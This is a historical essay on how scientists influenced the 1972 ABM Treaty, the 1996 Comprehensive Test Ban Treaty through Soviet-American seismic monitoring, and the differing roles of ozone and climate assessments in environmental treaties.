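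Millionshchikov was speaking in front of Soviet officials, so he may have concealed a private change of mind. The Soviet agenda for the meeting also included ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin", which was quite different from the position at Udaipur. But Doty regretted that the two sides had not managed to keep in close contact for the previous three years, which counts against the idea that frequent conversation had been steadily changing Soviet minds.

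The Americans had moved towards the Soviets in one respect. In 1964 they had wanted to ban defences first, but by December 1967 Wiesner had written a discussion paper accepting the Soviet position that any agreement should deal with offensive and defensive weapons together. Several Soviet participants welcomed this as new, and Millionshchikov said he was very satisfied with it. The two governments eventually limited both, signing the ABM Treaty alongside a cap on long-range missiles.

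Much of the persuasion may have happened later in the 1960s. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter from a committee of Soviet scientists, written when Soviet scientists were advising their government on President Reagan's missile-defence plan. The committee gave American physicists much of the credit for persuading leading Soviet colleagues, in the late 1960s, that missile defences were futile and would provoke an arms race. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists when the letter arrived, had gone to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

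The letter is good evidence because it comes from the Soviet side, but its writers were asking whether American scientists still opposed missile defence and had a reason to remind the Americans of their past success. Given the letter and the Americans' memories of Millionshchikov, it is likely that American scientists changed the minds of some important Soviet colleagues, though this probably took most of the decade.

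### What the leaders heard

To affect Soviet policy, the argument had to reach the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of a commission on arms control. The scientists had the connections. The president of the Soviet Academy, for instance, argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive missiles. But historians have found very little evidence that any scientist put the case against ABMs to the leaders directly. Evangelista searched the Soviet archives, which held less than one might hope, according to notes of a conversation with him (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

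In December 1967, nearly four years after Udaipur, Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, was still unwilling to pass the proposal on to his superiors. He told the Americans that it would be premature to take their questions to the government. If he recommended them to a leader, he would "be examined as if he were a student", and he did not want to be caught without answers.

At the same meeting, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov said that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal. But Millionshchikov, who chaired the session that day, later credited Pugwash with a list of treaties that included the 1963 test ban.

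Some officials, however, heard the Americans directly. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies several of the observers at the back of the room, including the first deputy defence minister, the General Staff officer responsible for disarmament, a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission and a KGB colonel attached to the Academy. Some stayed throughout and others came and went, but none joined the discussion. Shchukin, who was also a deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, did take part. So people near the top of the Soviet defence establishment heard the argument, whether or not Millionshchikov passed it on. Any reports the observers wrote for their superiors could settle much of the question.

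Soviet officials later made the argument themselves. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the two governments negotiated the treaty, opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Burr notes that the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern there that ABM systems were destabilising. Evangelista thinks such statements suggest that people who understood the argument had explained it to the leadership.

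The Soviet statements may also have been diplomatic language. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, attended the Moscow meeting of 1967 as a member of the American group. In May 1969, as President Nixon's national security adviser, he advised that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective and might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. By June 1972 he was telling members of Congress that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". Kissinger had heard the scientists' argument early, rejected its conclusion, and used it once he had a treaty to defend. Soviet leaders could also have used the argument without being persuaded by it.

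### Other reasons to give up missile defence

The strongest rival explanation is that Soviet defences did not work. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had significantly scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. American scientists had been predicting this weakness since 1964. But Soviet engineers knew their system far better than any visitor did and could have reached the same conclusion alone.

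The United States also had a technological lead, so the Soviet Union might lose a race in missile defence. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) calls the wish to avoid worsening the missile race a "powerful impetus" for Moscow to enter the talks. This motive overlaps with the scientists' argument, but a government does not need a theory of strategic stability to see that it is losing an expensive race.

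Before the 1967 meeting, American officials briefed the scientists who were about to travel. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), Foy Kohler of the State Department told them that Soviet defence spending was at least 10 per cent of national output and that Kosygin was conscious of costs. Kohler was much less sure about Brezhnev and the military.

Soviet leaders also had broader political and economic reasons to want an agreement. Adler lists their wish to secure formal equality with the United States, strengthen détente (the easing of tension between the two countries) and move money to the civilian economy. These motives explain why they wanted some treaty, but they do not fully explain why the leaders chose to restrict missile defence, since a government that still believed in its defences would have been reluctant to trade them away.

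The last rival explanation is that Soviet leaders learned the stability argument from American officials. This is hard to separate from the scientists' influence, because the scientists were partly working as messengers. Kohler urged them to press for formal talks. The briefing notes include a suggestion to tell the Soviets that MIRVs were a response to uncertainty about Soviet defences, and in Moscow Ruina and his colleague George Rathjens said something very close to this. Doty told the Soviet side that the group's views on strategy were close to the administration's, and he handed out copies of a speech by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. The study group chose its own members and formed its own opinions, but on this subject it was also a convenient channel for Washington.

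A 2022 case study, which relied heavily on Evangelista's research, reduced the question to two accounts of what Soviet leaders believed. In the first, all their technical advisers had given up on missile defence, so the leaders traded away something they thought useless for an agreement they wanted, and the scientists' stability argument made no difference. In the second, some advisers still had hopes for the technology, and the leaders needed that argument before they would restrict it. The study judged the two about equally likely but still called the treaty a big win for Track II diplomacy.

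Some readers found this too generous. One pointed out that 50-50 odds were hard to reconcile with the study's claim of "very large effects" and asked for explicit probabilities. A doctoral student in the history of arms control asked whether the talks were necessary or merely helpful, since the treaty had also required formal negotiations and Kissinger's private channel to the Soviet ambassador. The student also worried that the author had chosen Pugwash because it was a famous success.

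The author replied that the talks were not strictly necessary, since Soviet leaders might have accepted an American proposal anyway. The study, he or she added, was meant to show how much such talks can achieve at their best. That is a reasonable defence of the choice of case, but it does not address the complaint about the odds. An even chance that a few conferences changed a superpower's decision would be impressive, but it would not establish that they did.

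### Who wrote the terms

In 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of twelve ABM sites to protect American missile fields and provide some defence against accidental launches or a small Chinese attack. American scientists had a more visible effect on this plan than on Soviet policy. Adler cites Michael Brenner's finding that their testimony to Congress had discredited the administration's simple claim that more arms meant more security. That August the Senate split evenly on funding Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

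Burr attributes the weak support in Congress to worries about the arms race, the power of the defence industry and the technical problems of ABMs. Without enough support, Nixon could not build what he had planned, which made a strict treaty easier to accept. However, the scientists here were influencing their own legislature, and neither Pugwash nor the study group can take credit for that.

The main limits came from official negotiations. In April 1970 the United States offered to restrict each country to defending its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money for Safeguard. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest, and it reaffirmed its position in August. The Americans then wanted to protect missile fields as well, although Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for those sites. The Soviet side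 proposed an explicit ban on national missile defence, and the Americans readily agreed.

The final treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. It banned any defence of the whole national territory and any ABMs based at sea, in the air or in space. It also restricted radars and tests, and limited the upgrading of anti-aircraft missiles that might serve as ABMs. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, where it could have 100 interceptors. The United States kept one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which became fully operational in September 1975. Congress soon phased it out.

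The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew. It prohibited the national missile defence that President George W. Bush wanted, and his advisers regarded it as a relic of the Cold War.

### A qualified success

Pugwash and the study group probably *changed the timing or feasibility* of the ABM Treaty. At the end of 1967 senior Soviet scientists were still defending missile defence on moral grounds, and Moscow had not accepted an American invitation to official talks. Two years later the chief Soviet negotiator described ABMs as destabilising. American scientists had been making that case in Moscow in the meantime, and Soviet scientists later recalled that it had convinced their senior colleagues. If some Soviet leaders still believed in missile defence, the argument removed an obstacle to the treaty.

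The verdict is tentative because the failure of the Moscow system alone could explain most of the change. It would drop to *no visible effect* if Soviet files showed that the leadership had given up on missile defence on its engineers' advice before hearing the scientists' argument. A higher verdict would need evidence that the scientists affected the content of the treaty. The third link in the four-part test is the weakest because there is still no document that traces the argument from a Soviet scientist to Brezhnev or Kosygin and then into the Soviet delegation's instructions.

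## What did seismometers at a Soviet test site change?

Soviet scientists had much more direct access to their leaders in the 1980s than in the 1960s. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, advised Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. In the summer of 1986 Velikhov let American seismologists put instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The seismologists wanted to show that outsiders could check compliance with a ban on underground tests. The 1963 treaty had left those tests legal after the two sides failed to agree on inspections.

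The Academy's American partner was an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), rather than a scientific society. The NRDC often sued the US government. People who took part say the project revived the test ban in Congress and so helped to bring about the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion. Most of the detailed accounts come from these participants, especially the physicists Thomas Cochran of the NRDC and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some dates and distances, and on who had permission for what.

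### Three offers to watch one test site

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration wanted to develop new warheads and refused. Its officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating with small ones. That autumn, according to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), Velikhov proposed to von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen that a credible outside group could check whether the Soviets were still testing.

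Von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, found three candidates. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators, could monitor a moratorium only if the United States joined it. Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, needed the administration's consent, which it would not give. The third candidate, Cochran, needed neither US participation nor the administration's consent.

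Cochran had already tried appealing directly to Reagan and Gorbachev. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he described drafting identical letters to them in January 1986, asking them to let private scientists set up stations around both countries' test sites. The plan ended when a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the moratorium. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation, suggested working through the Soviet Academy, which turned out to have the government ties to get things done and enough distance from the foreign ministry to be willing to try.

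Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. At the end, Velikhov signed an agreement for the Academy, and Adrian DeWind, the lawyer who chaired the NRDC, signed for the Americans. According to von Hippel, writing in 1989, the project borrowed from its rivals by using Evernden's design for the monitoring system and making Charles Archambeau, a seismologist the Parliamentarians had recruited, its scientific director. Back in New York, Cochran and DeWind raised half a million dollars from each of three foundations at a meeting of charitable funders.

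### Who said yes

Before the workshop, DeWind and Cochran briefed John Whitehead, the US deputy secretary of state, who wrote back asking them to keep American policy in mind. He neither endorsed nor opposed the trip, and they took this as permission to proceed. DeWind's contacts also helped speed up approval for shipping the seismometers.

The Pentagon was hostile. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defence who dealt with arms control, was angry to learn that American scientists were working in the Soviet Union without his knowledge, according to Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the workshop (*Columbia University's Christopher Paine Oral History*). Perle later delayed visas for the Soviet seismologists, and they did not reach Nevada until 1988.

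Accounts differ on whether Velikhov had Soviet approval to sign. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that he sought government approval over a weekend before he signed. Cochran told Columbia University that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed, and Paine says Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. All three accounts may be right if Velikhov consulted some officials and avoided others.

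The gap nearly stopped the project. When the Americans landed in Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment, Velikhov was in hospital and they had no permission to travel on to the test site. Cochran got them moving by signing a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". They reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, less than two months after the workshop. When Gorbachev later took the matter to the Politburo, hardliners objected strongly, and Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they drop it. Velikhov told von Hippel that he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story is second-hand and flatters Velikhov, but the memorandum also suggests that the seismologists had got ahead of the Soviet government.

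### What the stations measured

The team set up three stations around the test site. Accounts of their distance from it range from 100 to 200 kilometres. The team first measured the background noise with portable instruments on a granite outcrop, and later put permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, where the noise is weaker. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions nearby. Because they knew the size, place and time of each blast, they could work out how well the local rock carried the waves. Seismologists need this figure to convert a tremor into a bomb's yield, a conversion the two sides had quarrelled over in 1959.

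They also chose instruments that could record fast vibrations. The slip in an earthquake takes time to spread along a fault, so much of the energy goes into slow waves. A small explosion lasts a fraction of a second and produces relatively more fast waves. Filtering out the slow waves can therefore expose an explosion that an earthquake would otherwise hide.

A Norwegian recording from 14 September 1979 shows the effect. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (vibrations per second), only a distant earthquake is visible. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, the earthquake fades and a narrow spike stands out. The spike came from a Soviet test in Kazakhstan of about half a kiloton, a few per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev what seems to be the same recording in July 1986. American opponents of a ban had argued that the Soviets might hide a test by waiting for an earthquake before firing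 the bomb, and the recording was good evidence against this. Rock absorbs high-frequency waves more quickly than low-frequency ones, so stations a few hundred kilometres from a test site should detect smaller explosions than stations in Norway can.

Still, the project verified little. The Soviets were not testing in 1986, and Cochran had agreed that the research did not depend on recording a nuclear test. The first seismograms showed earthquakes and no explosions, which was consistent with the moratorium but covered only a few weeks. They also did not settle the old worry that the Soviets might muffle tests in a cavern. The project was new because the Soviet government had let foreigners in.

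### Forty votes in the House

On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted by 234 to 155 to stop paying for American nuclear tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union continued its own halt in testing. On the House floor, Edward Markey, the measure's sponsor, held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. Paine, who worked for Markey, had set up a display about the project in the lobby members passed through on their way to vote. Paine recalled that even supporters of a test ban had thought the measure had no chance of passing.

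The timing is suggestive, but Markey and Paine had chosen to concentrate on testing in early 1986, before the Moscow workshop. They were carrying on the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people had demonstrated for a freeze in New York in June 1982, and the House had passed a non-binding resolution in 1983. Gorbachev's moratorium then gave the movement a practical demand. In *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, Cortright (2025) describes a petition for a joint moratorium that gained more than a million signatures in three months. He credits citizen activism and lobbying for the eventual halt in American testing and never mentions the seismometers. But Cortright ran one of the groups behind the petition, so he is no more neutral than the physicists.

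The seismograms displayed in the lobby seem unlikely to have decided the vote, since at least 40 of the measure's 234 supporters would have had to vote against it without them. The House also passed similar measures in 1987 and 1988, although the Soviets had resumed testing in February 1987 and there was no longer a moratorium to check. More likely, the freeze movement and Gorbachev had largely created the majority, and the project reassured its members.

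An opponent provided better evidence of the project's influence. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, an assistant to Perle, explained that his office had made verification its main public objection to a complete ban because the subject was such a "showstopper". He complained that the NRDC "was out to undermine the verification argument". Von Hippel quoted him in 1989 to show that the project had forced opponents to give their real reasons. It had, but the administration still wanted to go on testing, and the Senate rejected the House's limit three years running.

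Congress did win a concession from Reagan, who agreed to resume talks on testing in stages, beginning with better ways to check an unratified 1970s treaty that allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons. In 1988 American and Soviet weapons scientists visited each other's test sites for the Joint Verification Experiments. They ran a cable down a hole beside the bomb and worked out the yield from how fast the shock wave travelled along it. Paine told Columbia University that the experiments were a way to take over from the private scientists and keep testing going. He also said that seismic estimates had proved more accurate than those from the cable. Cochran had heard the same from seismologists but said he did not know whether it was true.

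The influence was probably greater on the Soviet side. Evangelista, who was not a participant, concluded in *The paradox of state strength* (online edition 2009) that a transnational community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in changing Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s. Gorbachev extended the moratorium through 1986, but the military then forced him to let testing resume while the American stations were still in Kazakhstan.

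### A warhead at seventy metres

Cochran had learned that a demonstration could put a subject on the front page when a scholarly paper would not. He and Velikhov chose the next demonstration on a flight from Nevada. The Soviet government wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and American negotiators replied that nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without an intrusive inspection. Velikhov obtained the cruiser *Slava* for a day, on 5 July 1989, off Yalta in the Black Sea, with a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers.

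The best result came from a Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector. Plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons as some of its atoms split spontaneously, and the detector picked them up from as far as 70 metres away, where it registered about one neutron a second. The Americans put a gamma-ray detector directly on the launcher and identified uranium and plutonium through roughly eight centimetres of steel. A third group failed to detect the warhead from a passing landing ship.

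The warhead was easy to detect because its launcher was above deck and had no shielding. Cochran later said he had known that such methods could not verify a ban on warheads at sea and had used the idea as a chance to do some experiments. The US Navy, which would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons, opposed letting Soviet inspectors aboard. No arms control treaty adopted the method.

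### The law of 1992

Much else had changed by the time Congress stopped American testing. In February 1989 an underground explosion at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive gas, and public anger in Kazakhstan forced the site to close. The Soviet Union moved its tests to the Arctic and carried out its last one on 24 October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced another moratorium. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, continued the moratorium and asked the United States to join. With its main nuclear rival gone, the United States had far less reason to develop new warheads.

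Democrats and Republicans in Congress introduced a bill for a one-year halt to nuclear testing. According to Cortright and to von Hippel's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), the version that passed the Senate, by 68 votes to 26, suspended tests for nine months, required the government to negotiate a complete ban, and ended American testing after 30 September 1996 unless another country was still testing. Before that date, it allowed up to 15 tests to fix problems with the safety or reliability of warheads. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure but signed it on 2 October 1992 because its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with money for Texas, his home state.

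The scientific argument had also changed. The weapons laboratories now argued that warheads would deteriorate without tests, and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons physicist, wrote reports for members of Congress disputing this. In spring 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests. She invited outsiders to the discussion, including Kidder and von Hippel, who doubted the technical case for the tests. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, thought the tests were politically necessary to win the laboratory directors' support for a treaty. O'Leary rejected the request, and President Clinton backed her against his defence secretary, his secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The laboratories got a well-funded programme for maintaining warheads without explosions. These scientists probably affected the decision, but as individual advisers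 O'Leary had chosen to consult.

### The slow route through Geneva

Other scientists had been preparing for a complete test ban since 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Unlike the NRDC's team, this was an official committee. Governments appointed its members, most of them seismologists, to work out how countries could pool their recordings. The group could not discuss whether a ban was a good idea, and for most of its existence it had no treaty to work for.

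The Group tested its designs in three worldwide trials. In the first, in 1984, stations mainly sent measurements read from their records, such as a wave's arrival time. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged the digital recordings themselves. In the third, which began in January 1995 while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, some stations sent data continuously to an international centre, which used the data to locate events, and others supplied recordings on request. The treaty adopted this arrangement, with 50 stations sending data continuously and 120 supplying it on request. Other experts added sensors that detect sound in the air and the oceans, and sensors that sample the air for radioactive debris. According to Cortright, the whole network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries.

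Unlike the 1958 experts, whose agreement had soon broken down, the Group had two decades to work and much better data. Its work would have mattered little if the governments had never decided to stop testing, and it had gone unused for eighteen years when treaty talks opened in 1994.

Those talks began because of Clinton's policy and the unusually good relations between Washington and Moscow after the Cold War. The American law gave them a deadline. Negotiations ended on 9 August 1996 without the consensus that the conference's rules required, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, six days before the law's deadline.

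### A ban that is not in force

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, a notice from the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organisation. In practice the ban mostly holds. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has openly tested since.

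The monitoring network already operates, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. This matters most for very small explosions. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, warned in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the network might miss one or be unable to tell it from a chemical blast or an earthquake. The United States has accused both China and Russia of very small tests. Kimball calls the seismic data on the alleged Chinese test, in June 2020, inconclusive. On Russia, a report from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank sceptical of the ban, quotes the State Department's 2020 finding that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield". Von Hippel and colleagues reply that Washington has produced no evidence for this. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response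 to the alleged tests.

Even the muffling theory of 1959 is still being studied. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that on 30 September 2026 the American agency in charge of nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test and learn how to recognise one.

### Credit for the 1996 treaty

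The Group of Scientific Experts *changed the timing or feasibility* of the treaty. Any complete ban would have needed a monitoring network, so governments would have included one without the Group. But the negotiators had less than three years, and they could use a design that seismologists had already tested around the world.

The seismic project barely earns the same verdict. Soviet refusal to admit foreign monitors had given American officials a respectable reason to oppose a ban, and Nawrocki's complaint shows that the project weakened it. However, Gorbachev accepted American inspectors in a missile treaty in December 1987, so the officials would probably have lost that reason within about a year and a half anyway. The Soviet collapse and the protests in Kazakhstan may have been enough to produce the 1992 law without the project. The best test would be the papers of senators who opposed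 a limit on testing in the 1980s and voted for the moratorium in 1992. If they changed their votes only because the Cold War had ended, the verdict should drop to *no visible effect*.

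## Why did scientific assessments move ozone talks further than climate talks?

The seismologists who prepared for the 1996 test ban were addressing a danger that governments already recognised. In talks about the atmosphere, scientists first had to convince governments that there was a danger. They have done much of this through international assessments, in which a large group of experts reviews the published research on a problem and reports the findings to governments.

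Ozone assessments have accompanied a very successful treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion* (2022), countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. Climate assessments have accompanied weaker agreements. The climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target.

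### Who writes, who reviews and who approves

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a say at almost every stage. Representatives of 194 governments agree on the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders and nominate authors, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*. The elected leaders choose the authors and may pick experts no government nominated, under the panel's rules of procedure (IPCC 2013). Outside experts comment on the first draft of each chapter, and governments and experts comment on the second.

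Governments "accept" the long chapters without debating the wording, and the authors remain responsible for them. But delegates approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, and the summary is all that most outsiders read. The authors may then revise a chapter to keep it consistent with the summary, so diplomats' edits to the summary can also change the chapter.

The ozone assessments have no session at which governments approve the text. Four scientists from universities and government agencies in Britain, the United States and Rwanda are leading the latest one, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the American ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA. NOAA's timetable lists two rounds of outside review and a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 to go over the executive summary, but no government approval. The treaty's members receive the finished assessment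 and decide what to do about it.

### From spray cans to Montreal

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

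The United States banned most CFC spray cans by October 1978, although Du Pont, the largest producer, refused to admit there was a problem (NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*). Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. But other uses kept growing, and by 1984 world production had passed its pre-ban level. In March 1985, after years of negotiation, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but required no cuts.

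Until 1985, each government could cite whichever national assessment suited it. That year the American space agency NASA, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and several other agencies organised a joint assessment by about 150 scientists. Negotiators now had a common account of the science and could concentrate on policy. In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists still disagreed about its cause two years later, so the negotiators left it out of their formal discussions.

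Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and required its members to review the controls regularly in light of new assessments. The members soon tightened the controls.

| Agreement | Limits on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
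| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

The best evidence that science caused the tightening is that Du Pont changed its mind. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company also had commercial reasons, since a ban would create a market for its substitutes, but those reasons can hardly have changed in three weeks.

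### Asking the companies that used CFCs

In 1979, experts were pessimistic about substitutes for CFCs. The RAND Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50 per cent. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, discusses both studies in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Both studies, even the one from the independent Academy, strengthened the industry's case against regulation. Companies held most of the technical knowledge and had no interest in helping anyone regulate them.

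UNEP set up four panels in 1988 under the protocol's review clause to assess atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics (UNEP's *Assessment Panels*). The technology panel's organisers recruited experts mostly from companies that used CFCs. They divided the experts into groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and each group judged specific replacements for specific uses. CFC producers could not take part until 1990, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction.

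The companies sent good people because the treaty had already obliged them to find substitutes, and the groups gave them a way to work on the problem together without breaking antitrust law. Experts from rival firms could also spot one another's exaggerations. The panel repeatedly reported that countries could cut further and faster than people had thought. According to Parson, its conclusions were usually right or slightly too cautious.

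The panel's work cannot explain the original treaty, since it began after governments had agreed to halve CFC use. Parson thinks the panel succeeded because governments had already agreed to that cut, and that similar groups produced weak reports when companies believed they could block further controls. Because of the 1987 limits, companies shared knowledge they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and governments used it to set stricter limits.

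Some of the technical assumptions behind the treaty were less sound. Governments exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, report that industrial emissions are now slowing the recovery. The layer is still on track to recover later this century, although unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026).

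### A network, a framing or an assessment?

Haas used ozone to test his theory of epistemic communities. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he argued that a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers gathered the evidence and took it to governments and manufacturers. In his view, the network influenced the timing and strictness of the controls by persuading individuals and taking over channels through which governments made decisions. UCLouvain's chart of the network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland and NASA's Robert Watson, but also Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. If Benedick belonged to the network, part of its influence on the American delegation came from having a member in charge of it.

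Karen Litfin, in her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses*, thought this approach gave only a partial picture. According to a review of the book (India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*), she put more weight on how people framed and interpreted the science. For example, models disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose, so American officials emphasised how much chlorine was building up in the atmosphere, which was easier to calculate. They pointed out that just stopping the increase would take a cut of about 85 per cent. This made a freeze on CFC production look plainly inadequate, even though the underlying science was the same.

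The 1987 negotiations support Litfin's account. The United States wanted eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community wanted a freeze or a small cut. They settled on a 50 per cent cut, which they reached by bargaining and did not take from any assessment. Her account fits 1990 less well, because the findings of 1988 were much less open to interpretation.

Parson's emphasis on assessments fits the later period better. The political scientist Robert Keohane praised Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, for breaking new ground on the role of assessments. Companies also deserve a larger place than Haas gave them. Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the problem lent itself to a technological solution, so much depended on the firms that could supply one.

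### Six advisers and no budget

Climate scientists seemed to be on the same path in 1985. An international group meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, had organised the meeting, but the participants spoke only for themselves. They asked the organisers to set up a small task force that could begin considering a global convention if one proved necessary.

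The three organisations created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986, and each nominated two of its six members. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, found that the group had no money, no specific mandate and no duty to report to governments. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. A private foundation eventually funded two workshops in 1987, which led to a proposal to limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objected that the science did not support a single global threshold, and that scientists were not qualified to decide how much warming society should tolerate.

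The group last met in 1990. Governments were dissatisfied with it and replaced it with the IPCC. The International Science Council, ICSU's successor, suggests that the group can be viewed as an antecedent of the IPCC, which is true mainly in this sense.

### Why governments wanted control

Agrawala traces the IPCC to an argument within the American government. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, hoped to repeat his success with ozone and wrote to the US secretary of state urging action on climate. When US agencies discussed his letter in 1986, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency supported the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. The Department of Energy complained that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". The department also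 had its own climate assessment, which had been competing with the Villach meetings for the same scientists.

An intergovernmental assessment was a compromise that the Department of Energy, the White House and supporters of a convention could all accept. The department would get its official experts, the White House would gain time, and the supporters would have a way to interest other governments. American officials also wanted to keep Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy.

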